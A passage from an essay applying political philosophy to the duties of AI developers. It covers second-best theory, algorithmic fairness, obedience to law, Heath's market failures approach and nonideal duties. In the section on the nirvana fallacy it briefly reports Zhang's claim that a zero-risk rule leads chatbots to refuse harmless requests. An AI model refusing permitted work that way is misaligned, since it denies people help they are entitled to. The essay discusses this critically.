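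- **A delayed law.** Legislators enact all three rules, to take effect in five years. Until then nothing changes.

Each of the four arrangements is closest to the ideal by a different measure. The bargain puts two ideal rules in force, and the others put none in force. The advisory agency looks most like the ideal institutions. If the courts work as described, strict liability comes closest to giving people what they would have under the ideal regime, though its institutions look nothing like that regime's. The delayed law leaves the fewest steps to take, since legislators only have to refrain from repealing it. Advice to choose whatever is closest to the ideal is therefore useless until someone specifies the measure.

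The choice of measure also affects how much the theorem matters. Wiens quotes an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin, in which a buyer wants a new silver Rolls-Royce but the dealer has none. A new silver Ford shares two of the Rolls-Royce's three features, but the buyer may prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes, which shares none. Nobody values newness or silver paint very much for its own sake, and Goodin accepted that problems of second best arise mainly when we describe an ideal by such surface features, as in "liberal democracy with a market economy". On his view, a society can go wrong by copying the ideal's institutions, but the theorem does not affect the ideal's fundamental values.

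Wiens thinks the theorem also applies to principles for balancing values such as freedom, equality and security. If a society cannot strike the ideal balance between freedom and security, it should not assume that the ideal balance between freedom and equality is still right. He illustrates this with a model in which a society's value is its freedom, equality and security multiplied together. The model is less convincing than the general argument, because both of its ideal balances reduce to the same equation (freedom equals twice the square of equality times security). A society that cannot strike one balance therefore cannot strike the other either, whereas the theorem is about conditions that remain attainable.

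In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Wolfgang Schwarz offers a partial defence of closeness to the ideal. He suggests that things valuable in themselves each add to the total independently, and that having more of them is always better. If so, the best attainable state is also the closest to the ideal, provided we measure closeness in those things alone. But this kind of closeness gives little practical help. To find the closest state, we would have to know how much of each valuable thing every attainable state contains, and how much each thing counts. With that knowledge, we could compare the states directly, without referring to the ideal.

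### Gaus on near and distant improvements

If we measure by counting the remaining steps, we assume that we can see where they lead. Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, doubted this in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). We know fairly well how people behave under institutions like our own, so we can predict the effects of a small change. We know much less about very different arrangements, because nobody has seen their parts work together. In a passage quoted in Räikkä's *Gaus on Ideal Justice* (2017), Gaus argues that we often face what he calls The Choice, between fairly certain local improvements and "pursuit of a considerably less certain ideal".

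The theory of the second best makes The Choice harder because the way to the ideal may run through arrangements worse than the present one. People who take that route accept a definite loss now for an uncertain gain later. The developer can hire outside testers and see what they find, but nobody in its industry has seen how five rivals behave during a compulsory six-month wait.

Räikkä replies that we often don't have to choose. He separates "policy claims," which take a bad fact as given for now, from "removal claims," which concern how to get rid of it. Both are about what to do in the real world. If children at a school bully one another, the principal can appoint one committee to work out how to end the bullying and another to decide how to handle cases that occur in the meantime.

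The two aims can still conflict. In Räikkä's story, the principal runs out of money and neither committee finishes its work. In another of his cases, members of a religious sect mistreat their children. One organisation campaigns to make the mistreatment a crime, while another persuades the sect to behave somewhat better. The improvement attracts publicity, and public pressure for a ban declines. Räikkä thinks such conflicts are fairly easy to solve. He says the school should get more money, if possible, and the two organisations should coordinate.

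More money would solve the principal's problem, but the problem exists because money is scarce. Coordination is a better answer, but the organisations cannot fully control how the public reacts to good news. Räikkä acknowledges a similar difficulty with refugee camps, where better conditions might weaken the pressure to close them. He leaves open whether his reply extends to large social ideals, but he does show that people should look for evidence of a conflict before they sacrifice either aim. A developer that claims it cannot both hire testers and support a testing law should have to explain why.

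### Closing a visible gap

Some of the clearest cases of misguided approximation come from computer programs that help decide who gets a job, a university place or parole. Researchers trying to make these programs fair often began by describing what they would expect in a fair world, such as equal acceptance rates for men and women. They then measured the gap between this and a program's decisions, and adjusted the program until the gap closed. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) identified this procedure as small-scale ideal theory and argued that it has the same faults.

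An admissions algorithm could be barred from considering applicants' gender but required to accept men and women at equal rates. Both requirements sound like features of a fair world. Lipton and two colleagues used real admissions data to study how such an algorithm would treat applicants to a graduate programme in computer science. Since it cannot use gender, it relies on clues like the applicant's subfield. It favours people in human-computer interaction, which more women have historically chosen, and marks down people in machine learning, where there are more men. The overall rates are equal, but a woman applying in machine learning is worse off because her application resembles a man's. The algorithm also gives women a reason to avoid the fields where they are scarcest.

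A gap between groups can also close without anything improving. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who refuses parole to every defendant. No group does better than any other, but every defendant can complain that the judge ignored the merits of their case. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that making sensitive attributes completely invisible can make discrimination harder to measure and correct.

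Fazelpour and Lipton point out that matching the ideal in one respect may widen the gap in another, so a decision-maker needs a further reason for choosing which gap to close. They recommend starting with the injustice people complain of, finding its cause, and asking who is responsible for changing it. Ideals then serve as hypotheses about what might help, which people can revise if the remedy fails. This advice suits a single company, because a company controls only its own decisions.

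Partial compliance can also turn fair advice into an unfair result. Suppose managers promote 40% of men and 30% of women, and a program advises them to promote 50% of each. If they follow the advice only for men, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 20. Advice to promote 40% of each group could not widen the gap, as long as managers follow or ignore it for each group as a whole.

*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) turns this into a formal standard. Advice is "compliance-robustly fair" if, whichever parts of it people follow or ignore, the outcome is at least as fair as the decisions they would have made without it. A legislature that expects partial compliance might want its rules to meet a similar standard. The developer does not need one this strict, because it already knows that its four rivals are not taking part and only has to consider that case.

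In *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, Estrada (2020) extends Fazelpour and Lipton's criticism to the whole field and suggests why ideals appeal to its researchers. Two scholars from different disciplines can easily agree that fairness is a virtue, but will find it much harder to agree on what it requires in a range of real cases. Estrada bases this explanation on his experience of the field rather than a survey.

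### The nirvana fallacy

An ideal can also mislead people into rejecting something useful. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach to public policy, in which people conclude that a real arrangement is inefficient because it differs from an ideal one. The nirvana fallacy is condemning a real option by comparing it with an unattainable one.

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, argues that many proposals for regulating AI rest on the three errors Demsetz found in this approach. The first is to assume that the grass is greener on the other side, for instance by listing the failings of AI companies without asking whether a government agency would do better. The second is to expect a free lunch. Zhang's example is a Chinese rule on generative AI that, as he reads it, tolerates no risk, so that chatbots refuse harmless requests and the public loses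 useful answers. The third is to judge a policy as if people could be different. Zhang thinks some researchers do this when they propose a legal duty of truthfulness for language models, because they overlook that people themselves speak carelessly.

Zhang says he is criticising a way of reasoning, not the conclusion of any specific proposal. His warning also applies to people who oppose regulation. He writes that AI companies under sufficient market forces will keep reducing the risks of their systems voluntarily. Where those forces are insufficient, anyone who relies on this claim is comparing a real government with an ideal market. The competitive firms in the pollution example have no reason to spend anything on the people they harm.

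Zhang therefore offers no general argument against the ideal regime, but he does help the developer avoid a narrower mistake. The developer might refuse to hire outside testers because, unlike the ideal body, they could not block a release. The developer should instead compare hiring them with releasing the model untested, and with other ways of spending the same money on safety.

### When approximation still works

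The theorem shows that meeting one more ideal condition does not always help, but it does not show that doing so will hurt. If each unit in the pollution example harms other people by $10 instead of $40, breaking up the monopoly without introducing a charge raises the net social benefit from $2,000 to $2,400. The monopoly and the competitive market produce the same net benefit when the harm is $20 a unit. The reformer should therefore break up the monopoly if the harm is below $20 but not if it is above, even though she moves equally far towards the ideal in both cases.

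It also applies only to certain obstacles. Wiens stresses that the worry arises when something upsets the balance between two of the things that matter, not whenever we fall short of an ideal. Even then, the remaining conditions can stay as they were if the parts of the problem are separable, which roughly means that they do not interact. Economists consider this rare in an economy with thousands of products, but it may be less rare among a handful of rules. For example, a creator gains as much from a $500 payment whether or not anyone tests the developer's models, so the lack of a testing rule is a poor reason not to pay. It would be a better reason if the developer took the money from its safety budget.

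The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that the presumption in favour of ideal rules returns when we don't know which way to depart from them. Suppose a fault elsewhere in the economy has shifted the best tax on some good away from zero, but we don't know whether the good should now be taxed or subsidised. Ng assumed that each further step away from the best rate does more damage than the last. A move in the wrong direction would then do more harm than an equal move in the right direction would do good, so we should leave the tax at zero, as the ideal rule requires.

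Lipsey objects that Ng begins with a market that already follows the ideal rule. Real reformers usually begin somewhere else, perhaps with a tax of 10%, and by the same reasoning they should stay there. Ng's argument therefore favours whatever the status quo is. Lipsey rejects this conclusion too, because the harm from a rising tax cannot keep accelerating. If it did, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce the whole community's welfare to zero, but the tax does no further harm once people have stopped buying peanuts. So a developer that doesn't know whether a lone pause would help cannot settle the question by citing either the ideal regime or its current practice.

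*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses second-best theory as useful for blackboard demonstrations but incapable of advancing the analysis of public issues. Lipsey replies that many of the policy decisions applied economists face have much narrower aims than maximising the welfare of a whole community. An economist can work out where a bridge would most reduce traffic congestion without the knowledge needed to solve for the entire economy. Similarly, a developer can find out whether outside testers catch dangerous faults that its own staff miss. If they do, it has a good reason to hire them, whether or not this brings the industry closer to the ideal regime.

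## Existing law, and what a firm owes beyond it

A developer that cannot derive its duties from the ideal regime can still use existing law as a standard. A legislature enacted it, all five developers can read it, and it binds them equally. A company that publishes its safety plan and reports its incidents as the law requires, but does nothing more, can at least cite a standard it did not write.

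Anyone who defends this position claims both that a company must do what the law requires, even when it thinks the law is mistaken, and that it owes nothing more. Philosophers have written a great deal in support of a duty to obey the law. The claim that obedience is enough needs a separate argument, because a duty to obey is compatible with a duty to do more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) distinguishes obeying the law from merely complying with it. A developer that publishes a safety plan it would have published anyway complies with a law requiring one, but it obeys that law only if it publishes the plan because the law requires it. A duty to obey therefore matters mainly when the developer would otherwise do something else.

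### Just institutions that exist

Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with "just institutions that exist and apply to us". By "natural" he meant that the duty does not depend on anything we have promised or accepted. It covers institutions that are just, or as just as we can reasonably expect in the circumstances. The ideal regulator of the five developers does not exist, so nobody can have a duty to comply with it. The duty also includes helping to establish just institutions that are missing, which is different from obeying them in advance.

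Critics asked how an institution comes to apply to someone who has not joined it. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagined an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers that runs its affairs justly and then demands dues from everyone it benefits. Being just does not entitle it to the money. Similarly, suppose some engineers and philosophers set up a private board, announce the payment rule and send the developer a bill for 2% of its revenue. The developer may think the rule is excellent and still wonder why it should pay this board.

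Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, answers the critics with an argument from Kant. Even well-meaning people who live side by side will come into conflict over resources, because each will act on their own view of what is just. They therefore need a common institution to settle disputes, whether or not they have agreed to have one. Waldron holds that an organisation can claim this role only if it is just, able to do the job, and legitimate, meaning that there is good reason to recognise it instead of any rival. An unchallenged state usually passes the test of legitimacy because everyone already looks to it to settle disputes. The private board fails this test, however good its rules are, because the other developers ignore it and nothing gives them reason to choose it over another board with different rules.

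Waldron also distinguishes insiders, whose claims an institution exists to settle, from outsiders. Insiders must accept the institution's decisions, while outsiders only have to refrain from undermining it. In 1985 French agents blew up a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour. French officials were then unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and France got other governments to press for the agents' release. The officials had never consented to New Zealand law or benefited much from it, but Waldron thinks most of us would still say they were wrong to obstruct New Zealand's courts. If so, consent cannot be the only source of duties towards legal institutions.

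### A common decision among people who disagree

So far, the developer has had the unusual advantage of knowing the best rules. In a real legislature, other people would dispute all three rules. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from this kind of disagreement. He argues that because citizens have conflicting interests and different views of justice, they can treat one another as equals only by deciding together, through a procedure that gives each an equal say.

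On this view, citizens have to obey a democratic law even when it is mistaken. Ten, in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, explains that Christiano values the democratic procedure separately from its results, so a bad result cancels the duty to obey only if it violates the public equality that made the procedure valuable. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, similarly argues that someone who disobeys a law we all had an equal say in making fails to respect our equality.

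Christiano puts the complaint against the disobedient citizen more sharply, saying that she treats herself "like a god or the others like children". The philosopher Jason Brennan quotes these words in *Judgments of Superiority* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), where he opposes the argument and classes part of it as semiotic, meaning that it depends on what an act expresses. But the complaint has more substance against a company. A citizen who breaks a law on principle usually changes little, whereas if a large developer replaces a public decision with its own ideal, its managers may decide the matter for millions of people who never had a vote on it.

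This objection is strong against private lawbreaking in the name of a better regime, but much weaker against a company that pays creators money it could lawfully have kept. The payment overrides nobody's vote and does not seem to treat anyone as a child.

### Raz on authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz justified authority by the service it provides. According to his normal justification thesis, a person should accept another's directives if following them will probably help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than following her own judgment would. The authority has to base its directives on those reasons. The person following a directive has to let it replace her own weighing of the case, since a patient who reconsiders every instruction from her doctor loses the benefit of the doctor's knowledge.

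Some of the reasons are moral. If it is wrong to invest in countries that tolerate slavery, a client should not defer to an adviser who finds the best returns there, even if the client only wants to be rich.

The law on reporting incidents is a good candidate for this kind of authority. Suppose each of the five developers has seen its models fail once in the same odd way. No single failure looks worth reporting, but a regulator with all five reports would see a pattern. A developer that decides case by case what to report will do worse, by its own standards of safety, than one that follows the law.

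Some of Raz's critics reply that he has described good advice rather than authority. Officials claim a right to punish people who disobey them, but a doctor has no right to punish a patient who ignores her, even if she knows best. Others object that Raz ignores how a directive came about. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz concludes that Raz's thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledges that many readers found his account implausible and defends a modified version.

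The account also gives the law less authority than its officials claim. *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* reports that Raz held there is no general obligation to obey the law. A statute may bind a developer on incident reports, where the regulator knows more than the developer, but not on a technical matter where the regulator knows less. The developer then has to judge who knows more in each case, and it will find it easy to think itself the expert. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that anyone who recognises a duty to obey must accept at least some area in which they obey regardless of their opinion of each law. A company with billions of dollars at stake has reason to make that area large.

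### Silent, outdated, captured and conflicting laws

These three arguments are strongest when the law is recent, clear and fairly made, but the law on a new technology is often none of these.

When no law covers a matter, the arguments for obedience don't apply, because there is no institutional decision, vote or directive to respect. Even if legislators considered a payment rule and voted it down, they decided only that the state would not compel payment. Besides the duty of justice, Rawls listed other natural duties, including duties to help people in need, not to injure others and not to cause unnecessary suffering. These duties apply whether or not a statute requires them, so a developer whose model injures people cannot defend itself by saying that the legislature had not yet addressed the subject.

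Other laws are outdated. Suppose the legislature wrote its safety-plan requirement when models only produced text, and the developer's new model controls machinery. Raz's argument is much weaker here, because the drafters had a different technology in mind. The democratic argument is stronger, since citizens had an equal say then and can amend the statute now. The developer rarely has to choose between the two arguments, because an outdated rule usually requires something useless rather than something wrong. It can write one plan about text and another about machinery.

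Capture weakens a law's authority more. Suppose the companies' lobbyists drafted the reporting law, and it counts a failure as an incident only if the company thinks it was serious. Viehoff's answer no longer applies, because citizens did not have an equal say. Raz's account does not support the law's authority either if the drafters wrote the definition to protect the companies. Waldron confines his argument to just institutions and leaves open what we owe to unjust ones. The developer should still file the reports, since they do some good. But it cannot treat the definition as the public's considered view of how much reporting is enough, especially if it paid for the lobbyists.

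Laws also differ between countries. On Waldron's account, a foreign company doing business in New Zealand has to accept the just decisions of a New Zealand court on that business, much as a New Zealander in France has to drive on the right. A developer that sells in several countries is therefore an insider in each. It can usually obey all their laws by meeting the strictest. But if one country orders it to hand over users' conversations after an incident and another forbids this, it cannot obey both, and none of the three arguments shows which law it should follow.

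The people at risk may live in yet another country. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat the question of which country's law an AI system should follow as open. It could be the country where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, or where the people it affects live. A developer can sometimes change the answer by moving its servers to a lenient country, but the same people still get hurt, and they had no say in that country's laws.

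### Forbidding, permitting and requiring less

How much this limits a conscientious company depends on how the law relates to the ideal rule. The law may forbid what that rule requires, permit it without requiring it, or require less of it.

The waiting rule could conflict with existing law. Suppose a competition statute forbids rivals to agree to restrict production, and courts would treat a joint six-month pause as such an agreement. If the five developers secretly agreed to wait, they would do what the ideal regime requires but break the law. All the arguments for obedience apply fully here. The statute protects customers from cartels, any cartel can claim to serve the public, and citizens have an interest in deciding for themselves which of those claims to accept. The developers could openly ask the legislature for an exemption. In the meantime, any one of them may still stop training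 by itself, because the statute forbids only the agreement.

The payment rule faces no such obstacle, because existing law neither requires nor prohibits payment. A duty to obey the law therefore gives the developer no reason to keep the money.

The law requires less for testing, since each company writes its own safety plan. A developer that hires outside testers and publishes their findings can also use that work to satisfy the statute. Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound" for the conduct of AI systems, to be combined with other approaches, and the phrase fits companies too.

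Some laws are exceptions because they set an exact requirement rather than a minimum, so a firm can't do better by exceeding it. If a regulator prescribes a one-page incident form so that it can compare companies, a developer that sends 400 pages in its own format makes the comparison harder. But the developer can send the form and publish the 400 pages elsewhere. A company that says the law does not let it do better should be able to name the statute that prevents it.

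### Heath's market failures approach

If a company's duties go beyond obeying the law, and the ideal regime does not settle what they are, we need another way to identify them. The philosopher Joseph Heath has developed the fullest proposal, which he calls the market failures approach, in the essays collected in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He argues that companies should not profit from the failures that well-designed regulation would correct, even where the actual law lets them.

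Heath first explains why we allow companies to seek profit at all. Economists have proved that when everyone pursues their own advantage, perfectly competitive markets produce Pareto efficient outcomes, in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The proof assumes, among other things, that no firm has the power to set prices and that no one's trade imposes an unpriced cost on third parties. Because competition has this benefit, we allow companies to treat one another in ways that would be ruthless among friends. For example, a shop may take customers from a neighbouring shop and drive that shop out of business.

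This justification covers only profits that companies earn in roughly the way the theorem describes, not profits from dumping costs on strangers or hiding faults from buyers. Heath compares the resulting duties to sportsmanship, where competitors play to win but do not exploit every lapse in the referee's attention. Companies should likewise minimise unpriced harms to others, reduce the gap between what they know and what their customers know, compete only through price and quality, and refrain from seeking tariffs or other protection.

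Correcting markets is mostly the state's job, but Heath calls the law "a somewhat blunt instrument". Regulators often lack the information to write a good rule, and some good rules would cost more to enforce than they save. Where regulation falls short, he thinks companies should behave as though the market were perfectly competitive. This asks them to follow an ideal that nobody has put into effect, though it is much narrower than a complete account of justice.

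For example, suppose a developer sells a voice-cloning service for $80 a year. Each subscription costs $50 to provide and is worth $100 to the customer. A few customers use the service to impersonate people's relatives on the phone, and the resulting fraud costs strangers an average of $60 per subscription. No law makes the developer pay for these losses. Checking identities and blocking suspicious requests would cost the developer $12 per subscription and reduce the losses to $5. Stricter checks would cost $20 and reduce them to $2.

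| Checks | Strangers' losses | Developer's profit | Profit if it paid for the losses | Net gain to customer, developer and strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $30 | −$30 | −$10 |
| Standard | $5 | $18 | $13 | $33 |
| Strict | $2 | $10 | $8 | $28 |

Under existing law, the developer profits most by running no checks. If a well-designed rule charged it for the losses, it would profit most by running the standard checks, which also produce the largest net gain. On Heath's approach, the developer should run the standard checks now, as if it had to pay the charge. Skipping them would earn it another $12, but that money would come from leaving strangers with another $55 of losses rather than from serving customers well. The approach does not require the strict checks, which would cost a further $8 to prevent $3 of harm.

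This reasoning supports the testing rule more than the ideal regime's other two rules. A developer knows more about its models' faults than buyers or bystanders do, and outside tests narrow the gap. A race between developers also puts third parties at risk, so under this approach each company has a duty to reduce the risks of a race, but no duty to wait alone if that would not reduce them.

The case for paying creators is the weakest. Training a model on a novel does not stop anyone else from reading it, so the efficiency argument for payment depends largely on whether unpaid authors would write less. But authors mostly complain that a company used their work without asking, and Heath's approach has little room for this complaint. The review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that if someone asks why she should follow Heath's rules, his answer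 does not appeal to rights or fairness.

### Objections, and what Heath can reply

Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, uses the theory of the second best to criticize Heath's approach. Real markets never meet all the conditions of perfect competition, so meeting as many as possible need not give the most efficient result. Steinberg concludes that Heath's approach gives no substantive ethical guidance.

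Heath's book offers a partial answer. He suggests looking at markets from the bottom up, where the perfect optimum is irrelevant to daily life and markets are valuable because each ordinary exchange leaves both parties better off. But in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024), Endörfer and Larue argue that once Heath gives up full efficiency, his approach demands too little. A monopolist who overcharges still benefits the customers who buy, so a standard of mutual benefit gives no reason to condemn the overcharging. Selling voice clones without any checks would also meet the standard, because the buyer and the seller both gain.

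Heath could do better by taking market failures one at a time. In the voice-cloning case, $12 of checks prevents $55 of harm. Some distortion elsewhere in the economy might reverse that result, but it would have to be large, and a critic should be able to name it. In the polluting monopolist's case, a pollution charge would do harm, but anyone could see that by looking at that one market. Steinberg's argument is therefore a good reason not to follow Heath's general instruction to act as though markets were perfect, but it does not show that a company can never tell when it is doing more harm than good.

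Efficiency can be hard to judge even in a single market. Endörfer and Larue consider a firm that saves money by dumping waste in a river, harming customers downstream. The efficient amount of pollution is not necessarily zero, since those customers may prefer some pollution and a lower price. To find the efficient amount, the firm would have to know how much each of them minds the pollution, and it cannot learn this from a market that does not price pollution. A rule to "minimise" harm hides this problem. Because firms lack this information, Heath's approach is limited mostly to large and obvious failures. For example, the developer does not know whether fraud costs strangers $50 or $70 per subscription, but the standard checks are worth buying at either figure.

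Heath's rules may also be ruinous for companies, since he admits that a firm that began to respect all of them on its own would quickly disappear from the market. But he holds that other people's failure to meet their moral obligations does not release anyone from their own. A company that gives in to competitive pressure has still done wrong, though it may have an excuse.

This is a demanding position, and how demanding depends on the developer's profit margin. The voice-cloning developer still makes $18 on each subscription after paying for checks, so it cannot claim that the market forces it to skip them. If rivals cut their price from $80 to $60 and the developer matched them while keeping the checks, it would lose money on each subscription, while they would still make $10. Heath would say that the developer still has the same duty, but a better excuse for not fulfilling it. Someone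 who thinks morality should not require a company to destroy itself for nothing will be inclined to say that the duty has changed, particularly if customers committing fraud would switch to a rival.

The deepest disagreement is about whether efficiency is the right ideal. In *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath’s Market Failures Approach* (2019), Cohen and Peterson agree that satisfying consumers' preferences is good, but dispute Heath's claim that Pareto efficiency is the morality implicit in markets. Endörfer and Larue challenge the ideal with an example. Ann grows red apples and has no savings. When blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses and she starves, while her competitor Bob prospers. Nobody has exploited a market failure, and the market is efficient both before and after the change, so nothing is wrong under Heath's approach.

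Heath replies that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh the harm to those who lose. He adds that a society that dislikes the distribution can tax and redistribute. But in Ann's case the move from one efficient outcome to another need not have produced any overall gain to offset her loss. Redistribution also makes some people worse off, whereas Heath recommended efficiency because changes that benefit everyone are less controversial.

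An illustrator who loses commissions to an image model is in Ann's position. Under Heath's approach she has no complaint about the fall in prices, however badly it hurts her. That may be right about prices, since few people think a company must protect its competitors' income. She may have a separate complaint if the company trained the model on her drawings, but it would rest on something other than efficiency.

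Endörfer and Larue also doubt that ethics can do much where regulation fails. They argue that companies without the information to find the efficient price cannot get it from good intentions, and that companies that do not care will ignore moral rules. Such rules help only companies that would act well if they knew how. This seems too pessimistic about a single willing firm. The voice-cloning developer can reduce the harm it causes, even if the market stays inefficient because its rivals do not care.

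Their own proposal is more modest than Heath's and easier to follow. Companies may make any exchange that benefits both sides, as long as they do not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, or exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. The proposal still requires the developer to check its customers, but it does not rely on the false assumption that the developer can work out what a perfect market would do.

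A further criticism concerns rent-seeking, in which firms pursue political favours instead of making better products. Heath counts it among the behaviour that leads to market failures, but *Moving Beyond Market Failure* classes it as government failure when the result is bad for society. The distinction matters when a developer lobbies for a licensing law that only it can satisfy. A duty to follow the law would not restrain the developer, because it would profit from the law, and a duty to imitate good regulation would restrain it only if it were honest about which regulations are good.

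### Dividing the work between states and AI companies

Heath's approach implies a division of moral labour, a view about which duties of justice fall on individuals, companies and the state. Companies should avoid pushing costs onto others, and legislatures should decide who should have how much. In *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, Lechterman asks whether this general kind of division still works for AI.

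On the traditional view, which goes back to Rawls's focus on the basic structure, principles of justice and democracy apply to society's background rules, not directly to firms or technologies. On this view, AI companies have no duty to make their models promote equality or to seek democratic input. If they try, they may even be guilty of "an illegitimate privatization of public responsibilities". Other writers reply that AI now so pervades economic, social and political life that these principles should apply directly to the models or the companies that make them. Lechterman thinks the traditional view needs major revision at best.

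The charge of privatisation fits some voluntary measures much better than others. When a developer blocks telephone fraud, it takes no decision away from the public, because no legislature is divided over whether fraud is acceptable. But to distribute $200 million to creators, it has to decide whether a novelist should get more than a photographer and whether people who wrote on internet forums count at all. Citizens disagree about such questions, and they have no vote in the company. It doesn't follow that the developer should keep the money, since giving it up is a different kind of act from choosing who receives it.

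Kolt and colleagues raise a similar worry about the written policies companies use to shape their models' behaviour, which they say are often opaque and written with little public input. They propose drawing more of the content of these policies from law made by legitimate institutions. For example, a model that markets a product would not make fraudulent claims, whether or not the law on fraud technically applies to it. They do not propose this as a substitute for regulating the companies.

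Law cannot supply all of the content, however. If a user asks a model whether abortion is wrong, the model will either answer or decline, and the developer has to choose which before any legislature takes up the question. The developer can publish its policy, explain it, and change it if a legislature later decides otherwise. It can likewise pay the $200 million into a fund that creators help to run, on terms that a later statute can replace.

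## How other actors' failures change what a developer owes

To work out what it owes today, a developer has to decide which facts to take as given. Suppose it predicts that its four rivals will keep training larger models and that it cannot stop them. Suppose its managers also predict that they would abandon a six-month wait after two months. Both predictions describe conduct that falls short of the ideal rules, but only the first can help show that the developer owes less.

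### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review, and nothing prevents him from doing so. But if he accepts, he will not get round to writing it, which would be worse than declining.

Jackson and Pargetter thought he should decline. As actualists, they judged an option by what the agent would actually do after choosing it. Possibilists judge it by the best the agent could do after choosing it, so they think he should accept. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) opens with a similar case, in which a guest at an ex-partner's wedding could be pleasant all evening but would choose to get drunk and ruin it.

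Jackson and Pargetter partly answered the worry that actualism lets people escape their duties by being unreliable, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). They held that the professor ought to decline, and also that he ought to accept and then write the review. He cannot do both, but he can still meet all his obligations. He ought to decline only because he would fail to write the review after accepting, and if he accepted and wrote it, that reason would disappear. So even philosophers who think he should decline agree that he ought to accept and write the review.

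Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, explains how David Estlund uses the professor to distinguish two kinds of requirement. An aspirational requirement is what an agent ought to do, however unlikely the agent is to do it. A concessive requirement is what the agent ought to do given that it will not meet the aspirational one. The professor's aspirational requirement is to accept and write the review, and his concessive requirement is to decline. Estlund is willing to assume that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but an agent who can do something and simply won't may still have a duty to do it. Someone who meets only the concessive requirement has still failed to meet the aspirational one.

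Suppose the developer is considering promising to accept its outside testers' verdict. Its managers know from experience that they would overrule the testers before a big launch. A broken promise would mislead the people who use the model, so the managers had better not make the promise. But this is only their concessive requirement, meaning what they ought to do given that they would break the promise. They could make the promise and keep it, so their habit of overruling testers is no defence against the complaint that they should do both.

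### The assistant and the lifeguard

Enoch accepts all this for a single agent, but points out that political questions nearly always involve several agents. Suppose the professor has an assistant who answers his invitations. The professor's habit gives the assistant a good reason to decline on his behalf, even though it does not excuse the professor himself.

Speed limits work the same way. Suppose the best maximum speed on a motorway is 110 kilometres an hour, but many drivers exceed any limit by about 10%. The authorities may do better to set the limit at 100. They can plan around the drivers' habit, but a driver caught speeding cannot treat that habit as a given.

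Another agent's failure can also create a duty. Suppose a child is drowning in a pool, and a bystander who swims fairly well could save him without much danger. If a lifeguard is on duty, the bystander may not have to jump in. But if the bystander knows that the lifeguard will not, he has to jump in himself. This is not a concessive requirement, because he is not making up for any failure of his own.

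Enoch generalises from such cases, arguing that we should treat the expected behaviour of third parties like any other fact about the circumstances, and that whether that behaviour is wrong makes no difference in itself. It would be odd for the bystander to ask whether the lifeguard is breaking a duty or has a good excuse, since the child needs help either way.

He limits the principle to third parties, since what we may do to an attacker may well depend on whether the attack is wrong. He also mentions borderline cases. If customers avoid a shop because of one employee, whether the owner may dismiss her could depend on whether the customers want better service or are racist. Someone's wrongdoing can also matter indirectly, for instance if covering for them would encourage them to do it again.

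The developer could easily be in the bystander's position. Suppose it discovers a dangerous fault that probably affects all five companies' models. Under the ideal regime, it would report the fault to the testing body, which would warn everyone else. Because that body does not exist, the developer must itself warn its rivals and the public, a duty it would not have under the ideal regime.

### Whose failure, and whose action

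Enoch advises asking who is failing to comply and whose action is in question. An agent's own noncompliance does not excuse its action. A company can easily blur the line between its own noncompliance and that of others by describing its own decisions as facts about the world.

Suppose the developer signs a contract in January that will cost it $300 million if its rented chips stand idle. In June it announces that it cannot afford to wait six months before training a larger model. The penalty may be a good reason not to wait this year, but the developer had already accepted the waiting rule when it signed, and it could have negotiated a break clause. It should at least admit that it made waiting expensive, and it should not sign the same contract again.

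The same mistake can be hard to notice in a forecast. When a developer predicts that "the race will continue," it is partly predicting its own behavior, because it is one of the five companies racing. It should instead ask what the other four would do if it stopped.

People in the same company can also be in different positions. If the head of safety knows that the chief executive will ignore the testers' findings, she is in the assistant's position and can reasonably refuse to announce publicly that the company will follow them. The chief executive is in the professor's position. If he says "the company will never agree to that", he is partly reporting his own decision.

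Enoch calls such people "entangled agents", because each acts as an individual and also helps determine what a larger group does. He doubts that one can say anything both general and informative about how their duties combine. That seems right about shareholders and directors, who have some control over a company but rarely all of it. The chief executive can treat a hostile board as a circumstance only after trying to persuade it.

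### Fair shares and taking up the slack

Suppose ten people ought to give 100 each to a famine fund that needs 1,000, but five give nothing. If the other five give 100 each, the fund has only 500. To reach 1,000, they would each have to give 200.

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argued that the five still owe only 100. He regards helping people in need as a joint project in which each person has a share, and he thinks it would be unfair if people who had done their shares also had to do the shares others left undone. Others, including Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska, defend duties to take up the slack, which means doing more than one's fair share because others have not done theirs.

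Enoch thinks Murphy looks only at the relationship among the givers. A starving person also has a relationship with each of them. A donor who knows the fund is 500 short might ask whether the people who gave nothing acted wrongly or had already done all they should. Enoch finds this question out of place, because the answer does not seem to affect how much the donor should give.

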